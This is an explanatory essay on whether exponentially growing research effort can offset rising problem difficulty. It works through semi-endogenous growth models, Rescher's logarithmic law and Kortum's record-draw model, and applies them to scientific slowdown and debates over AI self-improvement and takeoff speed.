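# Can more researchers make up for harder problems? Growing research inputs, China's scientists and the pace of progress

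## The argument and the terms it uses

In many fields of science and technology, each further advance takes more work than the last. But the world also has far more scientists than it had a century ago, and they have more money and better equipment. Some writers on the future of science conclude that progress must slow because advances are getting harder. Others reply that the pace also depends on how fast research resources grow and how large they were to begin with. The same dispute arises in the economics of growth, because new technology is the main source of rising living standards over the long run. It also arises in forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI), where it affects predictions of how quickly AI systems could improve once they do some of the research themselves.

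### From rising difficulty to a slowdown

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves wrote an article for *MIT Technology Review* disputing the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecast of a "singularity" by 2045, when AI would surpass human intelligence and technological change would become too fast to foresee. Allen and Greaves argued that a "complexity brake" slows science. The deeper researchers go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it, and the more complicated their theories become. Their main example was the brain. A memory chip has billions of identical transistors, but evolution has refined each brain circuit separately, so neuroscientists who look closer find more variation. Understanding the brain, they wrote, "is getting harder as we learn more". The economist Arnold Kling, who quoted the passage in *The Complexity Brake*,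 thought the same was true of cancer and macroeconomics.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks the argument into steps. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. Programmers could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, by copying a brain, or by building something equivalent from scratch. The first route would require brain science to speed up massively before 2045, and the second also requires knowing how the brain's parts behave. The third depends on AI research, which has its own complexity brake. AI Impacts objected that these claims are qualitative, so nobody can work out from "progress is slow" and "there is far to go" whether researchers will get there by a given date. The outline also has no step about how many neuroscientists there will be or how much funding they will have.

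François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, makes a stronger version of the argument because he starts from the growth in resources. He argues against the "intelligence explosion", the idea that an AI able to improve its own design would get better at doing so, and so improve ever faster. In a 2017 essay, he wrote that modern scientific progress is "measurably linear", meaning that it adds about the same amount in each period. He judged that physicists achieved about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. He had given the reasoning earlier, in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). By the figures he cites there, the number of scientists doubled roughly every 50 years from 1500 to 1900, then grew about tenfold in 50 years during the twentieth century. If all those extra people produced only steady progress, each discovery must take far more research effort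 than it used to.

The argument depends on how one measures progress. In an AI Podcast interview, François Chollet dismissed counts of papers and patents, which mostly track how many people work in science. He relied instead on a survey by the physicist Michael Nielsen, who asked experts to rate the importance of past discoveries and found that the ratings stayed flat over time. That is weak support for calling progress "linear", since experts' ratings have no natural unit. Chollet called his view an intuition and "not like a mathematical proof".

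In the 2012 essay, Chollet simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries. Each discovery has a random impact and requires a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers work one after another, and each uses 100 points of effort to make the set of remaining discoveries with the highest total impact. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher collects 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet called this decline exponential and concluded that exponentially growing resources would just offset it, leaving linear progress.

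Those three figures do not show an exponential decline, which would reduce them by the same percentage each time. They fall by 61 percent and then by 21 percent. The running totals (801, 1,111 and 1,357) are much closer to a square-root law, under which four times as many researchers achieve twice as much. Under that law, if effort grew exponentially, progress would too, at half the growth rate, until few discoveries were left.

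Chollet's conclusion also depends on how fast resources grow compared with difficulty. In his model of a self-improving AI, progress stays linear only if resources grow by about the same factor as difficulty. If resources grow faster, progress is faster than linear, and if they stop growing, progress fades towards zero. He forecast that science will slow down as the resources devoted to it dwindle. His case for a slowdown therefore requires resource growth to fall.

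### The reply from growing inputs

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had worked out a similar relation in *Scientific Progress* (1978). Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, explains the deduction. Rescher started from two observations: first-rate discoveries arrive at a steady rate, and the resources going into science grow exponentially. Both can be true only if returns are logarithmic. Write F for the discoveries made so far, R for the resources invested so far, and k and c for constants:

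F = k · log R + c

If R grows exponentially at rate g, then log R rises by g every year and F rises by k · g every year, so F grows linearly. Every doubling of the total investment brings the same number of discoveries. In Cotton-Barratt's medical example, if research funding grows by 3 percent a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, then each 3 percent added to the field's resources yields about 0.6 months of healthy life.

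*Peirce and Rescher on Scientific Progress and Economy of Research* (1981), a review of Rescher's work, reports his conclusion that science would advance ever more slowly in a world without economic growth. This follows from the formula, in which each doubling of total investment brings the same number of discoveries. A field that has run for ten years on a fixed annual budget needs another ten to double its total investment, then twenty to double it again, then forty.

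The logarithmic law is approximate. Roland Wagner-Döbler tested it on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (2001), comparing the number of people in each discipline with the number of first-rate contributors. The law held for the mature disciplines, but a square-root law fit their early phases better. The ratio between investment and returns also fluctuated a good deal. Cotton-Barratt doubts that a count of eminent contributors is a good measure of progress, but the early-phase result suggests that extra people add more to young fields than to old ones.

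Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon considered both forces in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), a paper on when human-level AI might arrive. They listed the depletion of easy discoveries among the things that could delay it, and the growth of the world's scientific output, including China's and India's, among those that could speed it up. A forecast would need to estimate the size of each effect as well as its direction.

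Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet's 2017 essay in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He broadly agreed that recent science had advanced linearly, but he blamed human bureaucracies, a handicap he would not expect in a single unified AI. He countered the general claim that self-improving systems cannot grow exponentially by pointing out that world economic output has done so. He argued that every input the economy needs must have kept up, or people have found a way around it. This is a fair objection to the general claim but weaker evidence about science, since output also grows when there are more workers and machines.

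Yudkowsky also guessed at the returns to research inputs. He thought that computer processors a thousand times as fast would speed up AI research at most fivefold, and that researchers whose brains ran a thousand times as fast might speed it up fiftyfold. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so if each doubling speeds up research by the same proportion, his guesses imply a gain of at most a little under a fifth per doubling of processor speed and nearly a half per doubling of thinking speed. He gave no measurements for either guess, but both imply steeply diminishing returns and a large total gain.

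Many arguments that progress will slow assume that inputs stay fixed, as Gwern Branwen pointed out in answering one about AI. The writer Ramez Naam had supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor only about 1.4 times as intelligent as that team, or 70 percent as intelligent as itself. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Branwen replied that Naam's reasoning holds the amount of computation fixed. If the same difficulty is instead described as a steeply rising amount of computation for each doubling of intelligence, the outcome depends on how much more computation the AI can get. Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* makes a similar point about oil companies, which have to drill deeper than they did a century ago but have bigger drills.

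The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander went further in *Is Science Slowing Down?* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), arguing that people should have expected constant progress from exponentially growing inputs all along. Psychology began with perhaps ten people, who might have had ten ideas worthy of a textbook. It now has around a hundred thousand experimenters, and nobody expects a hundred thousand such ideas from each generation. If American economic growth had risen in proportion to the number of researchers since 1930, it would now be about 50 percent a year.

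These examples show that a fall in output per researcher is no sign of a sudden crisis. Alexander admits that they do not explain why inputs and difficulty should stay in balance. Chollet suggested in his interview that this may happen because the scientific community expects steady progress and adjusts its spending to get it. If he is right, the balance could last as long as funders can afford the spending. If the balance is a coincidence, inputs could outgrow difficulty or fall behind it.

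### Growth, inputs and difficulty

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage. A field of 100 researchers that grows by 7 percent a year has about 197 after ten years and 387 after twenty, while a field that adds seven researchers a year has 170 after ten years and 240 after twenty. The doubling time is how long an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. It is roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate, so a field growing by 7 percent a year doubles in about ten years. *How AI could slow scientific progress*, a recent statement of the slowdown view, puts the doubling time of published papers at 12 years, or about 6 percent growth a year.

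The growth rate is separate from the starting level. A field with 100 researchers that grows 10 percent a year takes about 30 years to overtake a field with 1,000 researchers that grows 2 percent a year.

Research input, or research effort, means everything that goes into research in a given year. An analyst might measure a laboratory's input by its 50 staff, its $10 million budget, or a mixture of the two. Economists often prefer the effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker, or roughly how many researchers the money could hire. The economist Matt Clancy gives this example in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD. Suppose an industry spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000 a year, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. Spending has quadrupled, but the effective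 number of researchers is 1,000 in both years.

On the output side, the broadest measure of technology is total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. If the same workers with the same machines produce 2 percent more than last year, total factor productivity has risen by 2 percent. The measure is imperfect, and Clancy cites work that attributes part of its slower growth in the United States since 2000 to causes that have little to do with technology, such as consumers spending more of their money on services.

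Research productivity is the growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort spent on it. Slate Star Codex illustrates this with computer chips. If 1,000 researchers once raised the number of transistors on a chip by 35 percent a year, and 18,000 now achieve the same growth rate, research productivity has fallen by a factor of 18.

Problem difficulty is the inverse of the same ratio, or the effort needed for one more improvement of a given proportional size. With those numbers, a 1 percent improvement used to take about 29 researchers working for a year and now takes about 514. Difficulty measured this way would rise if discoveries were being depleted, but also if laboratories were less well run, as with the bureaucracies Yudkowsky describes, so the ratio cannot distinguish between these causes.

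The word "proportional" in that definition is disputed. Clancy notes that American corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year between 1980 and 2008, while research effort stayed roughly constant. Measured in bushels, corn research became no harder. But because yields rose from about 100 bushels per acre to about 150, the yearly gain fell from 1.5 percent to 1 percent, so research became harder by the proportional measure. Michael Webb, one of the economists behind the chip figures, defends the proportional measure with an example. A new material that makes transistors 5 percent smaller in one dimension fits 5 percent more of them on a chip, whether the chip held a hundred before or a million. The choice of unit also explains how people can describe the same history as both linear and exponential. When the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, the transistor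 count grows exponentially, while the number of doublings grows linearly.

### What follows from the definitions

Growth economists combine these terms in one equation. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, write the long-run growth rate as the effective number of researchers multiplied by their research productivity. Since difficulty is the inverse of research productivity, this amounts to:

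growth rate of technology = research effort ÷ problem difficulty

If difficulty and effort both double, technology keeps growing at its old rate. If difficulty doubles but effort triples, technology grows 50 percent faster, and if effort rises by only 50 percent, it grows 25 percent slower. Knowing that difficulty has doubled is therefore not enough to predict the rate of growth. This is the whole of the reply to Allen, Greaves and Chollet. It is hard to dispute because the equation follows from how economists define research productivity, but for the same reason it is no evidence about the actual pace of progress. Clancy writes that, historically, increased effort has "at least partially" made up for falling research productivity.

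The reply also does not imply that growing research inputs will make up for harder problems. At the conference that prompted Alexander's essay, someone objected that the number of researchers cannot grow exponentially forever, because eventually everyone who could be a researcher would be one. Alexander answered on Slate Star Codex that exponential trends have often outlasted confident predictions of their end. For example, a sceptic in 1970 would have wrongly dismissed the idea of a million transistors on a chip. He added that AI might one day do the research when there are too few people to do it. But he conceded that the growth in transistors per chip, his best example, seemed to be slowing.

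## When two exponentials compete: growth rates and constant factors

Dividing research effort by problem difficulty gives the pace of progress at one moment, but a forecast also needs the path of each over time. The simplest assumption is that both grow exponentially and neither affects the other. Gwern Branwen's notes on *Scientific stagnation* describe something like this. He argued that diminishing returns alone predict little, because difficulty may be rising exponentially but so may resources, with "different exponents, or different constant factors". The exponent is the growth rate, and the constant factor is the starting level. Raising either one for research effort speeds up progress, but for very different lengths of time.

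### Growth rates

Write S0 for today's research effort, n for its growth rate, D0 for today's difficulty and d for the rate at which difficulty rises. After t years:

effort = S0 · e^(nt)

difficulty = D0 · e^(dt)

Here e is about 2.718, the base of natural logarithms, and n = 0.04 stands for growth of 4 percent a year, compounded continuously. Dividing effort by difficulty gives:

pace = (S0 / D0) · e^((n − d)t)

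The pace is the growth rate of technology, so a steady pace means technology improves by the same percentage every year. The pace starts at S0/D0 and then changes at the rate n − d, the growth rate of effort minus that of difficulty. If effort grows faster than difficulty, progress speeds up. If they grow equally fast, the pace stays constant, and if difficulty grows faster, progress slows. Only the gap between the two rates affects the trend, so progress slows just as quickly when effort grows 10 percent a year and difficulty 11 percent as when effort grows 1 percent and difficulty 2 percent.

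Suppose difficulty rises by 5 percent a year, which is close to a real estimate. David Warsh, in *The great productivity stagnation*, quotes Bloom and colleagues' finding that American research productivity halves every 13 years, which works out at 5.3 percent a year. In 69 years, difficulty doubles five times, to 32 times its starting level. Effort growing at 4 percent a year doubles only four times, to 16 times its starting level, so the pace of progress halves. Effort growing at 6 percent doubles six times, to 64 times its starting level, so the pace doubles. If technology improves by 2 percent a year today, after 69 years it will improve by 1 percent a year in the first case and 4 percent in the second.

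The 4 percent figure is also realistic. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), use about that rate as the default growth in the number of researchers. With difficulty still rising by 5 percent a year, the pace of progress as a multiple of today's would be:

| Growth of effort per year | After 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
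| 4% | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 5% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6% | 1.28 | 1.65 | 2.72 |
| 8% | 2.12 | 4.48 | 20.1 |

An error of one percentage point in either growth rate changes the 25-year forecast by about a quarter and the 100-year forecast by a factor of 2.7. Few measurements of research are accurate to within a point, so the model is much more useful for the next few decades than for the next few centuries.

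In this model, technology keeps improving as the pace slows, but the total improvement is limited. If technology improves by 2 percent a year now and difficulty grows one percentage point a year faster than effort, the natural logarithm of technology can rise by at most 0.02 / 0.01 = 2. Technology can then never become more than e², or about 7.4, times as good as it is today. If effort grew one percentage point faster, there would be no limit.

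Branwen's notes use a historical example to show that comparing total output in two years can hide a large decline in output per scientist. World population rose from about 1.6 billion in 1900 to about 6 billion in 2000, a factor of 3.75. Branwen assumes for the sake of argument that the average scientist was half as productive in 2000 as in 1900. If the number of scientists rose only in proportion to population, total output would still have grown by a factor of almost 1.9, with the number of scientists rising by 1.3 percent a year and productivity falling by 0.7 percent a year.

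### Constant factors

Now suppose that the number of researchers triples overnight and afterwards grows at its old rate. S0 becomes three times as large, so the pace triples, but n and d stay where they were. If effort and difficulty were growing equally fast, the tripled pace lasts indefinitely. If difficulty was growing faster, the pace starts to fall at once, and it returns to its original level after

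t = ln 3 / (d − n)

The natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.1, so the gain from tripling the number of researchers lasts about 110 years with a gap of one percentage point and about 27 years with a gap of four. The gain from a ninefold increase lasts only twice as long, because a ninefold increase is two triplings. With a four-point gap, a country would need to triple its researchers every 27 years to keep the pace from falling below its original level. Averaged over time, that is an extra 4 percent growth a year, which equals the gap.

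Over a few decades, a constant factor can matter more than the gap between growth rates. If a field's workforce triples but difficulty then grows one percentage point a year faster than effort, the field will still be progressing 2.2 times as fast after 30 years as it did before the tripling. After 200 years, its pace will have fallen to 0.4 times the original. A government planning research for the next generation could reasonably care more about the tripling, while someone asking whether science will eventually stall would care about the gap.

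The technology gained in the meantime remains after the pace has fallen back. In the example with a ceiling of 7.4 (e²) times today's technology, tripling the number of researchers doesn't stop progress from fading, but it raises the starting pace from 2 to 6 percent a year and the ceiling to about 400 (e⁶) times today's level.

In practice constant factors take effect gradually, so they are hard to distinguish from growth rates. Branwen's example was "a billion Chinese 'coming online'" for research, which he thought would compensate for a lot. But a country can join world research only once, so if its arrival tripled the number of researchers over 30 years, it would add about 3.7 points to the annual growth of effort during those years and nothing afterwards. An analyst who measured n in the middle of the period and projected it forward would mistake a one-off increase for a permanent trend.

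### Naam's argument about self-improving AI

Ramez Naam's case against runaway AI improvement is a useful test of these distinctions because it rests mainly on difficulty. He made it in two posts on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog, *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears* and then the more mathematical *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*. His example was the simulation of molecules in computational chemistry. Computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since the 1950s, yet these simulations remain hard because the work grows faster than the size of the molecule. Even with the fastest and least accurate methods, it grows as N², where N is the molecule's size, so a molecule twice as large takes four times as much computation.

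Naam assumed that designing a mind works the same way, with difficulty rising as the square of intelligence. From that assumption, he calculated that an AI's successor would be 70 percent as intelligent as the AI, so each generation would be less intelligent than the one before.

The 70 percent figure cannot be literally true. As Branwen pointed out in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the AI could easily copy itself, producing a successor with 100 percent of its intelligence. The 70 percent rule would also have prevented the human team from building an AI twice as intelligent as itself. Naam's follow-up post has a more consistent version, which a reader, Paul Baumbart, put into a spreadsheet. This version defines intelligence as the ability to do AI research and starts with a system of intelligence 1 that can create one of intelligence 2. For almost any nonlinear difficulty, the gains shrank from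 one generation to the next.

In the squared case, creating a mind of intelligence 2 takes 2² = 4 units of work, so a system of intelligence 1 must be able to do 4 units per generation to create one. A system of intelligence 2 can do twice as much work, 8 units, which is enough to create a successor of intelligence √8, or about 2.8. The next two generations reach about 3.4 and 3.7, and the series approaches 4 without passing it.

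The results so far assume a fixed amount of computing, which was Branwen's main objection. Suppose instead that computing doubles with every generation, so that a system of given intelligence can do twice as much work as before. The system of intelligence 2 now does 16 units of work and creates a successor of intelligence 4. That successor, with four times the original computing, does 64 units and creates one of intelligence 8. Difficulty is still the square of intelligence, but intelligence doubles every time. Tripling computing just once has a smaller effect, because it raises the ceiling on intelligence from 4 to 12 but doesn't remove it.

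Branwen also accused Naam of ignoring constant factors. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science from which Naam borrowed the N² rule, describes how work grows with the size of a problem and deliberately leaves out how quickly a particular machine does each step. Two designers working under the same rule can still differ a hundredfold in speed because one has specialised chips or better code. On an N² problem, the faster designer can solve a problem ten times as large in the same time. Naam's chemistry example supports Branwen's point better than Naam's, because under an N² rule a trillion times more computing allows chemists to simulate molecules a million times as large.

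Exponential difficulty is a more serious obstacle. If every additional atom doubled the work, a trillion times more computing would allow only about 40 more atoms. In a later debate, Dvorsky and Naam's *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, Naam said that for some hard problems exponentially more computing yields roughly linear progress. This argument already allows for growing resources, so the objection that he holds them fixed does not apply. But its conclusion is also milder, because linear progress continues as long as computing keeps growing exponentially.

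Branwen's answer to exponential difficulty was that people seldom need exact solutions. Naam's example was the travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. An exact solution can take an enormous amount of computation, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible length. Nobody knows whether mind design allows similar shortcuts. If it does, the difficulty of finding a good design could rise much more slowly than that of finding a perfect one.

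### What the reply leaves open

Branwen's reply shows that improvement need not die out just because difficulty rises faster than intelligence, but it doesn't show that improvement would run away. That would require resources to grow fast enough, and Branwen gave no growth rate for either resources or difficulty. He argued that a capable AI might obtain thousands or millions of times more computing, but in the model a single increase of that size is only a constant factor. He acknowledged that anyone wanting to set limits on AI would need a detailed analysis of how computation turns into capability and how much more computation an AI could get. Showing that the limits are far away would require the same analysis.

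Naam was also more careful than the reply suggests. He noted in his follow-up post that its curves left out the benefit of new hardware over time, although they included hardware that the AI designed for itself. Even critics who expected hardware to keep improving agreed with him about the speed of self-improvement. In *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears* (2014), the novelist William Hertling imagined a first AI that needs 10,000 computers and has 1,000 ideas to test for improving itself. If each test takes 12 hours and the AI cannot run several at once, testing them all takes 1.4 years.

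But Hertling also assumed that computing power doubles every 18 months, so ten years later the same AI would need only 100 computers. The original 10,000 machines could then run a hundred copies, which would finish the same tests in five days. The work would go about a hundred times faster, provided that later improvements took no more tests than the early ones.

In *Takeoff Speed*, the computer scientist Aaron Roth reached a conclusion between Naam's and Branwen's. In his model, an AI does research at a rate proportional to its intelligence, which depends on all the research it has accumulated. Under squared difficulty, intelligence is the square root of accumulated research. A more intelligent AI does research faster, which exactly offsets the lower return on each unit, so intelligence rises linearly without exploding or leveling off. It does level off when every system must design its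 successor from scratch. A commenter objected that Roth had held the number of machines fixed, and that growth could accelerate even with strongly diminishing returns to research if the AI could also invest in building more computers.

More recent models show that holding computing fixed does not by itself determine how capability grows. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, reviews models in which an AI system's capability, A, increases at a rate of k · A^r, where k is a constant. If r is 0, capability grows linearly, as in Roth's squared case. If r is 1, growth is exponential, and above 1 it is faster than exponential, even with constant computing. Naam's conclusion therefore holds for some values of r and fails for others, and neither he nor Branwen had an estimate of r.

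Ord does support the claim in the title of Naam's second post. Each round of improvement takes time, for instance to train and test a new system. Unless that time shrinks quickly towards zero, capability cannot reach infinity at a particular date, however large the gain from each round. It can still grow faster than exponentially.

How fast difficulty rises also depends on the scale used to measure ability. Ord notes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly by the standard Elo rating, but exponentially by their odds of beating a player of fixed strength. Difficulty that rises with the square of ability on one scale can rise exponentially on the other. Naam's definition of intelligence as the ability to do AI research avoids the ambiguity in principle, but he offered no measurements on that scale.

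### Difficulty that rises by itself

The model with two independent exponentials has a serious weakness because it assumes that difficulty rises whatever researchers do. If all research stopped for 50 years and difficulty kept rising by 5 percent a year, scientists would return to find their problems 12 times as hard, although nobody had discovered anything in the meantime.

A few causes of rising difficulty might grow even in a field that discovered nothing. For example, some participants at the conference Scott Alexander describes on Slate Star Codex blamed low productivity on grant-writing and interminable junior positions. Alexander himself thought scientists had already made the easy discoveries. A man examining his own urine discovered phosphorus in the 1670s. To make element 117, scientists needed a rare isotope produced in Tennessee, a reactor and a particle accelerator in two Russian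 cities, and a custom-made isotope of calcium. Element 117 would have been just as hard to make if chemists had found the easier elements a century sooner.

The historical record suggests that extra research effort produces extra progress, which then makes the remaining problems harder. The research effort behind computer chips grew eighteenfold while chips kept improving at about the same rate. By the figures Alexander cites, crop research grew between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the measure, while soybean yields kept rising by about 1 percent a year. If difficulty rose with time, regardless of research, it would have had to rise, by coincidence, at just the right speed in each field to cancel that field's growth in effort.

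The two assumptions lead to different predictions about a large increase in research. In the clock model, if effort and difficulty are growing equally fast, a single tenfold increase in effort makes progress ten times as fast permanently. MacAskill and Moorhouse instead assume that ideas become harder to find as researchers find more of them. On their figures, the number of researchers would have to keep growing by 40 percent a year instead of 4 to keep technological progress ten times as fast. Their assumption also implies a milder slowdown, because difficulty would rise more slowly if progress slowed.

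## When difficulty depends on progress already made

Growth economists have assumed since the 1990s that research gets harder because earlier research succeeded. They adopted this assumption because their previous models had predicted that growth would accelerate, and it did not.

The best known of those models is Paul Romer's, from 1990, which later won him a Nobel Prize. Romer stressed that ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use one at once. The Stanford economist Charles Jones illustrates this in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021) with a spreadsheet program. A million office workers need a million computers, but somebody has to write the program only once. Each idea can therefore raise everyone's income, so a world with more researchers should be richer per person. Romer also needed a rule for how research produces growth, and he chose a very simple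 one:

growth rate of technology = α · S

Here S is research effort and α is a constant. Under this rule, a fixed number of researchers keeps technology growing at the same percentage rate forever, and five times as many researchers make it grow five times as fast. *Draft for comment*, an essay on the history of these models, quotes Romer himself calling exponential growth "more like an assumption than a result of the model".

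Jones compared the rule with the record in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). The number of scientists and engineers in American research and development had grown from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million in 1987, but the growth rate of income per person had not risen in any similar way. His companion paper, *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (1995), made the objection more general. American growth rates had gone through no large, lasting changes, so anything that sets the long-run growth rate must also have held steady, unless other changes offset its own. Research effort, however, had grown. The economist Samuel Kortum started from the same puzzle in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997). American research employment had grown sixfold in four decades while productivity growth and patenting stayed roughly constant.

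Jones's solution was to let the existing level of technology, A, affect the results of research. In the notation he uses now:

growth rate of technology = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

Economists call this an idea production function. Lambda (λ) is the percentage by which progress speeds up when research effort rises by 1 percent, and beta (β) measures how much harder research gets as technology advances. If β is 3, doubling technology cuts the growth from a given research effort to one-eighth. Romer's rule is the case where β is 0 and λ is 1.

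The parameter β combines two opposing effects. Past discoveries give researchers better tools and more knowledge, but they also use up the easy ideas. If β is between 0 and 1, past discoveries help on balance, but not enough for constant research effort to keep technology growing by the same percentage each year. If β is exactly 1, constant effort adds the same absolute amount each year, as when a crop's yield rises by one bushel per acre every season. If β is greater than 1, constant effort adds a smaller absolute amount each year.

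Paul Segerstrom's 1998 version describes technology as a ladder on which each rung raises productivity by the same percentage. If the rungs are 10 percent apart, with β = 3 and λ = 1, each rung takes 1.1³, or about 1.33, times as much research as the one below it. Technology doubles after a little over seven rungs, and a rung then takes eight times as much research as at the start.

### The steady growth rate

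Write g for the growth rate of technology and n for the growth rate of research effort. If effort grows by n percent a year, S^λ grows by λ · n percent. If technology grows by g percent, A^(−β) shrinks by β · g percent. The pace of progress therefore changes at the rate

growth rate of g = λ · n − β · g

The first term is the push from growing effort, and the second is the drag from rising difficulty. The drag depends on g itself, so fast progress slows down and slow progress speeds up. The two terms balance when

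g* = λ · n / β

If λ = 1, β = 3 and effort grows at 4.5 percent a year, steady growth is 4.5 / 3 = 1.5 percent a year. Jones infers a β of about 3 for the American economy, if λ is 1. If technology were growing at 1 percent, the push would be 4.5 and the drag 3, so growth would speed up. At 3 percent, the drag would be 9, so growth would slow down.

When λ is 1, difficulty rises at β · g. On the steady path, that is 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 percent a year, the same rate as effort. If effort grew at 6 percent instead, technology growth would settle at 2 percent and difficulty growth at 6 percent. If effort grew at 3 percent, they would settle at 1 percent and 3 percent. If effort and difficulty were independent exponentials, a gap between their growth rates would last forever. Here the gap closes because how fast difficulty rises depends on how fast researchers make progress. The same holds for other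 values of λ, although below 1 some of the measured difficulty comes from researchers getting in each other's way.

A fast decline in research productivity therefore need not mean that a field is running out of ideas quickly. Bloom and colleagues found that it fell by 6.8 percent a year for computer chips, faster than the roughly 5 percent for the American economy as a whole. Yet Jones estimates that β is only about 0.2 for chips, against 3 for the economy. Chip research became harder faster because companies increased their research effort faster and made far more progress, an explanation Bloom and colleagues also suggest.

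In this model, progress also slows less severely if research effort stops growing. With λ = 1, every year of one researcher's work adds the same amount to A^β, so technology rises with the cube root of accumulated research when β is 3. If effort in the worked example freezes at today's level, growth falls from 1.5 percent to 0.75 percent after 22 years and 0.27 percent after a century, but technology never reaches a ceiling. After 100 years it is about 1.8 times as good as today, compared with 4.5 times if effort had kept growing. If difficulty instead rose by 4.5 percent a year regardless of progress, technology could never exceed about 1.4 times today's level.

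### Level effects and growth effects

Now suppose the number of researchers triples once and then continues to grow at 4.5 percent a year. The pace of progress immediately triples to 4.5 percent. But faster progress also makes difficulty rise faster, at first by 13.5 percent a year. The pace of progress falls to about 2.25 percent after 15 years and 1.8 percent after 31, and eventually returns to 1.5 percent.

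| Years after the tripling | Growth of technology per year | Growth of difficulty per year | Technology compared with no tripling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5% | 13.5% | the same |
| 5 | 3.2% | 9.6% | 12% higher |
| 15 | 2.3% | 6.8% | 26% higher |
| 31 | 1.8% | 5.4% | 36% higher |
| 50 | 1.6% | 4.8% | 41% higher |
| 100 | 1.5% | 4.5% | 44% higher |

Technology ends up higher by a factor of 3^(λ/β), here the cube root of 3, or 1.44. Economists call this a level effect, because technology stays 44 percent higher permanently but grows at its old rate. A growth effect would change the growth rate itself, which in this model requires a lasting change in the growth rate of effort or a change in λ or β. To keep technology growing at 4.5 percent a year, for example, effort would have to grow by 13.5 percent a year indefinitely.

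This is why economists call the theory "semi-endogenous". Growth is endogenous because it comes from research inside the model. But its long-run rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, and that ultimately depends on population growth, which the model takes as given. A research subsidy that doubles the share of people working in science permanently raises living standards but not their long-run growth rate.

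Education works the same way in Jones's account. If each year of schooling makes a researcher 5 percent more productive, giving everyone 20 years of it raises researchers' productivity once, by a fixed amount. For the quality of researchers to grow exponentially, people whose parents had twice as much human capital would have to learn twice as much per hour, and Jones sees essentially no evidence of that.

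Level effects can still dominate for a long time. By Jones's rough accounting, population growth contributed only about 0.3 percentage points of the 2 percent annual growth in American income per person since 1950. The rest came mostly from changes with a level effect, such as more schooling, a larger share of people in research and better use of talent. These changes continued for half a century, so anyone looking only at the growth rate could have mistaken the growth they produced for a permanent trend.

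How long a level effect takes to play out depends on the growth of inputs. Jones calculates how many years an economy needs to get halfway back to its steady growth rate:

years to halfway = ln((g0 + g*) / g0) / (β · g*)

Here g0 is growth at the start. After the tripling, growth gets halfway back to its steady rate, reaching 3 percent, in a little over six years. In Jones's own example, an economy starts at 2 percent growth and has a steady rate of 1 percent. It gets halfway back in 14 years if β is 3, but takes 203 years if β is 0.2, his figure for computer chips. Because β · g* equals λ · n, the 203-year case with λ = 1 assumes that effort grows by just 0.2 percent a year. Effort in chip research grew by nearly 7 percent a year. At that rate, a field progressing at twice its steady pace would get halfway back in about six years rather than 203.

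### Research as repeated draws

Jones chose his equation because it fitted the facts, while Kortum derived a very similar one from an account of what researchers do. In *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), the forerunner of his 1997 article, each researcher has ideas at a steady average rate. Each idea is a way of making some product, and its quality is drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Producers use only the best idea found so far, so a new one is worth patenting only if it is better than all earlier ones.

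The first idea always sets a record, the second does so with probability 1/2, and the hundredth with probability 1/100. These chances are the same whatever the distribution, because any of the first hundred draws is equally likely to be the best. The expected number of records after I draws is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/I ≈ ln I + 0.58

That gives about 2.9 records after 10 draws, 5.2 after 100 and 7.5 after 1,000. Each tenfold increase in research adds about 2.3 records, which is Rescher's logarithmic law of first-rate discoveries. Kortum's model produces this law by chance alone, without assuming that scientists have become less able or laboratories worse run. It also implies that research must grow exponentially to keep the flow of patents constant.

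How much each record improves technology depends on the tail of the distribution, or how common exceptionally good ideas are. In a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 3, the chance that a draw exceeds x is 1/x³, so one draw in 1,000 exceeds 10 and one in 8,000 exceeds 20. The best of 1,000 draws is typically around 10 and the best of 8,000 around 20, so researchers need eight times as many draws to double the quality of their best find. If the number of draws grows by 4.5 percent a year, the best find improves by 1.5 percent a year. The exponent of the distribution plays the same role as Jones's β.

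When a draw from a Pareto distribution sets a record, it beats the old record by the same percentage on average, however high the old record was. With an exponent of 3, the average margin is 50 percent. Kortum proved that no other distribution has this property, so a constant flow of patents produces constant percentage growth only if the distribution is Pareto.

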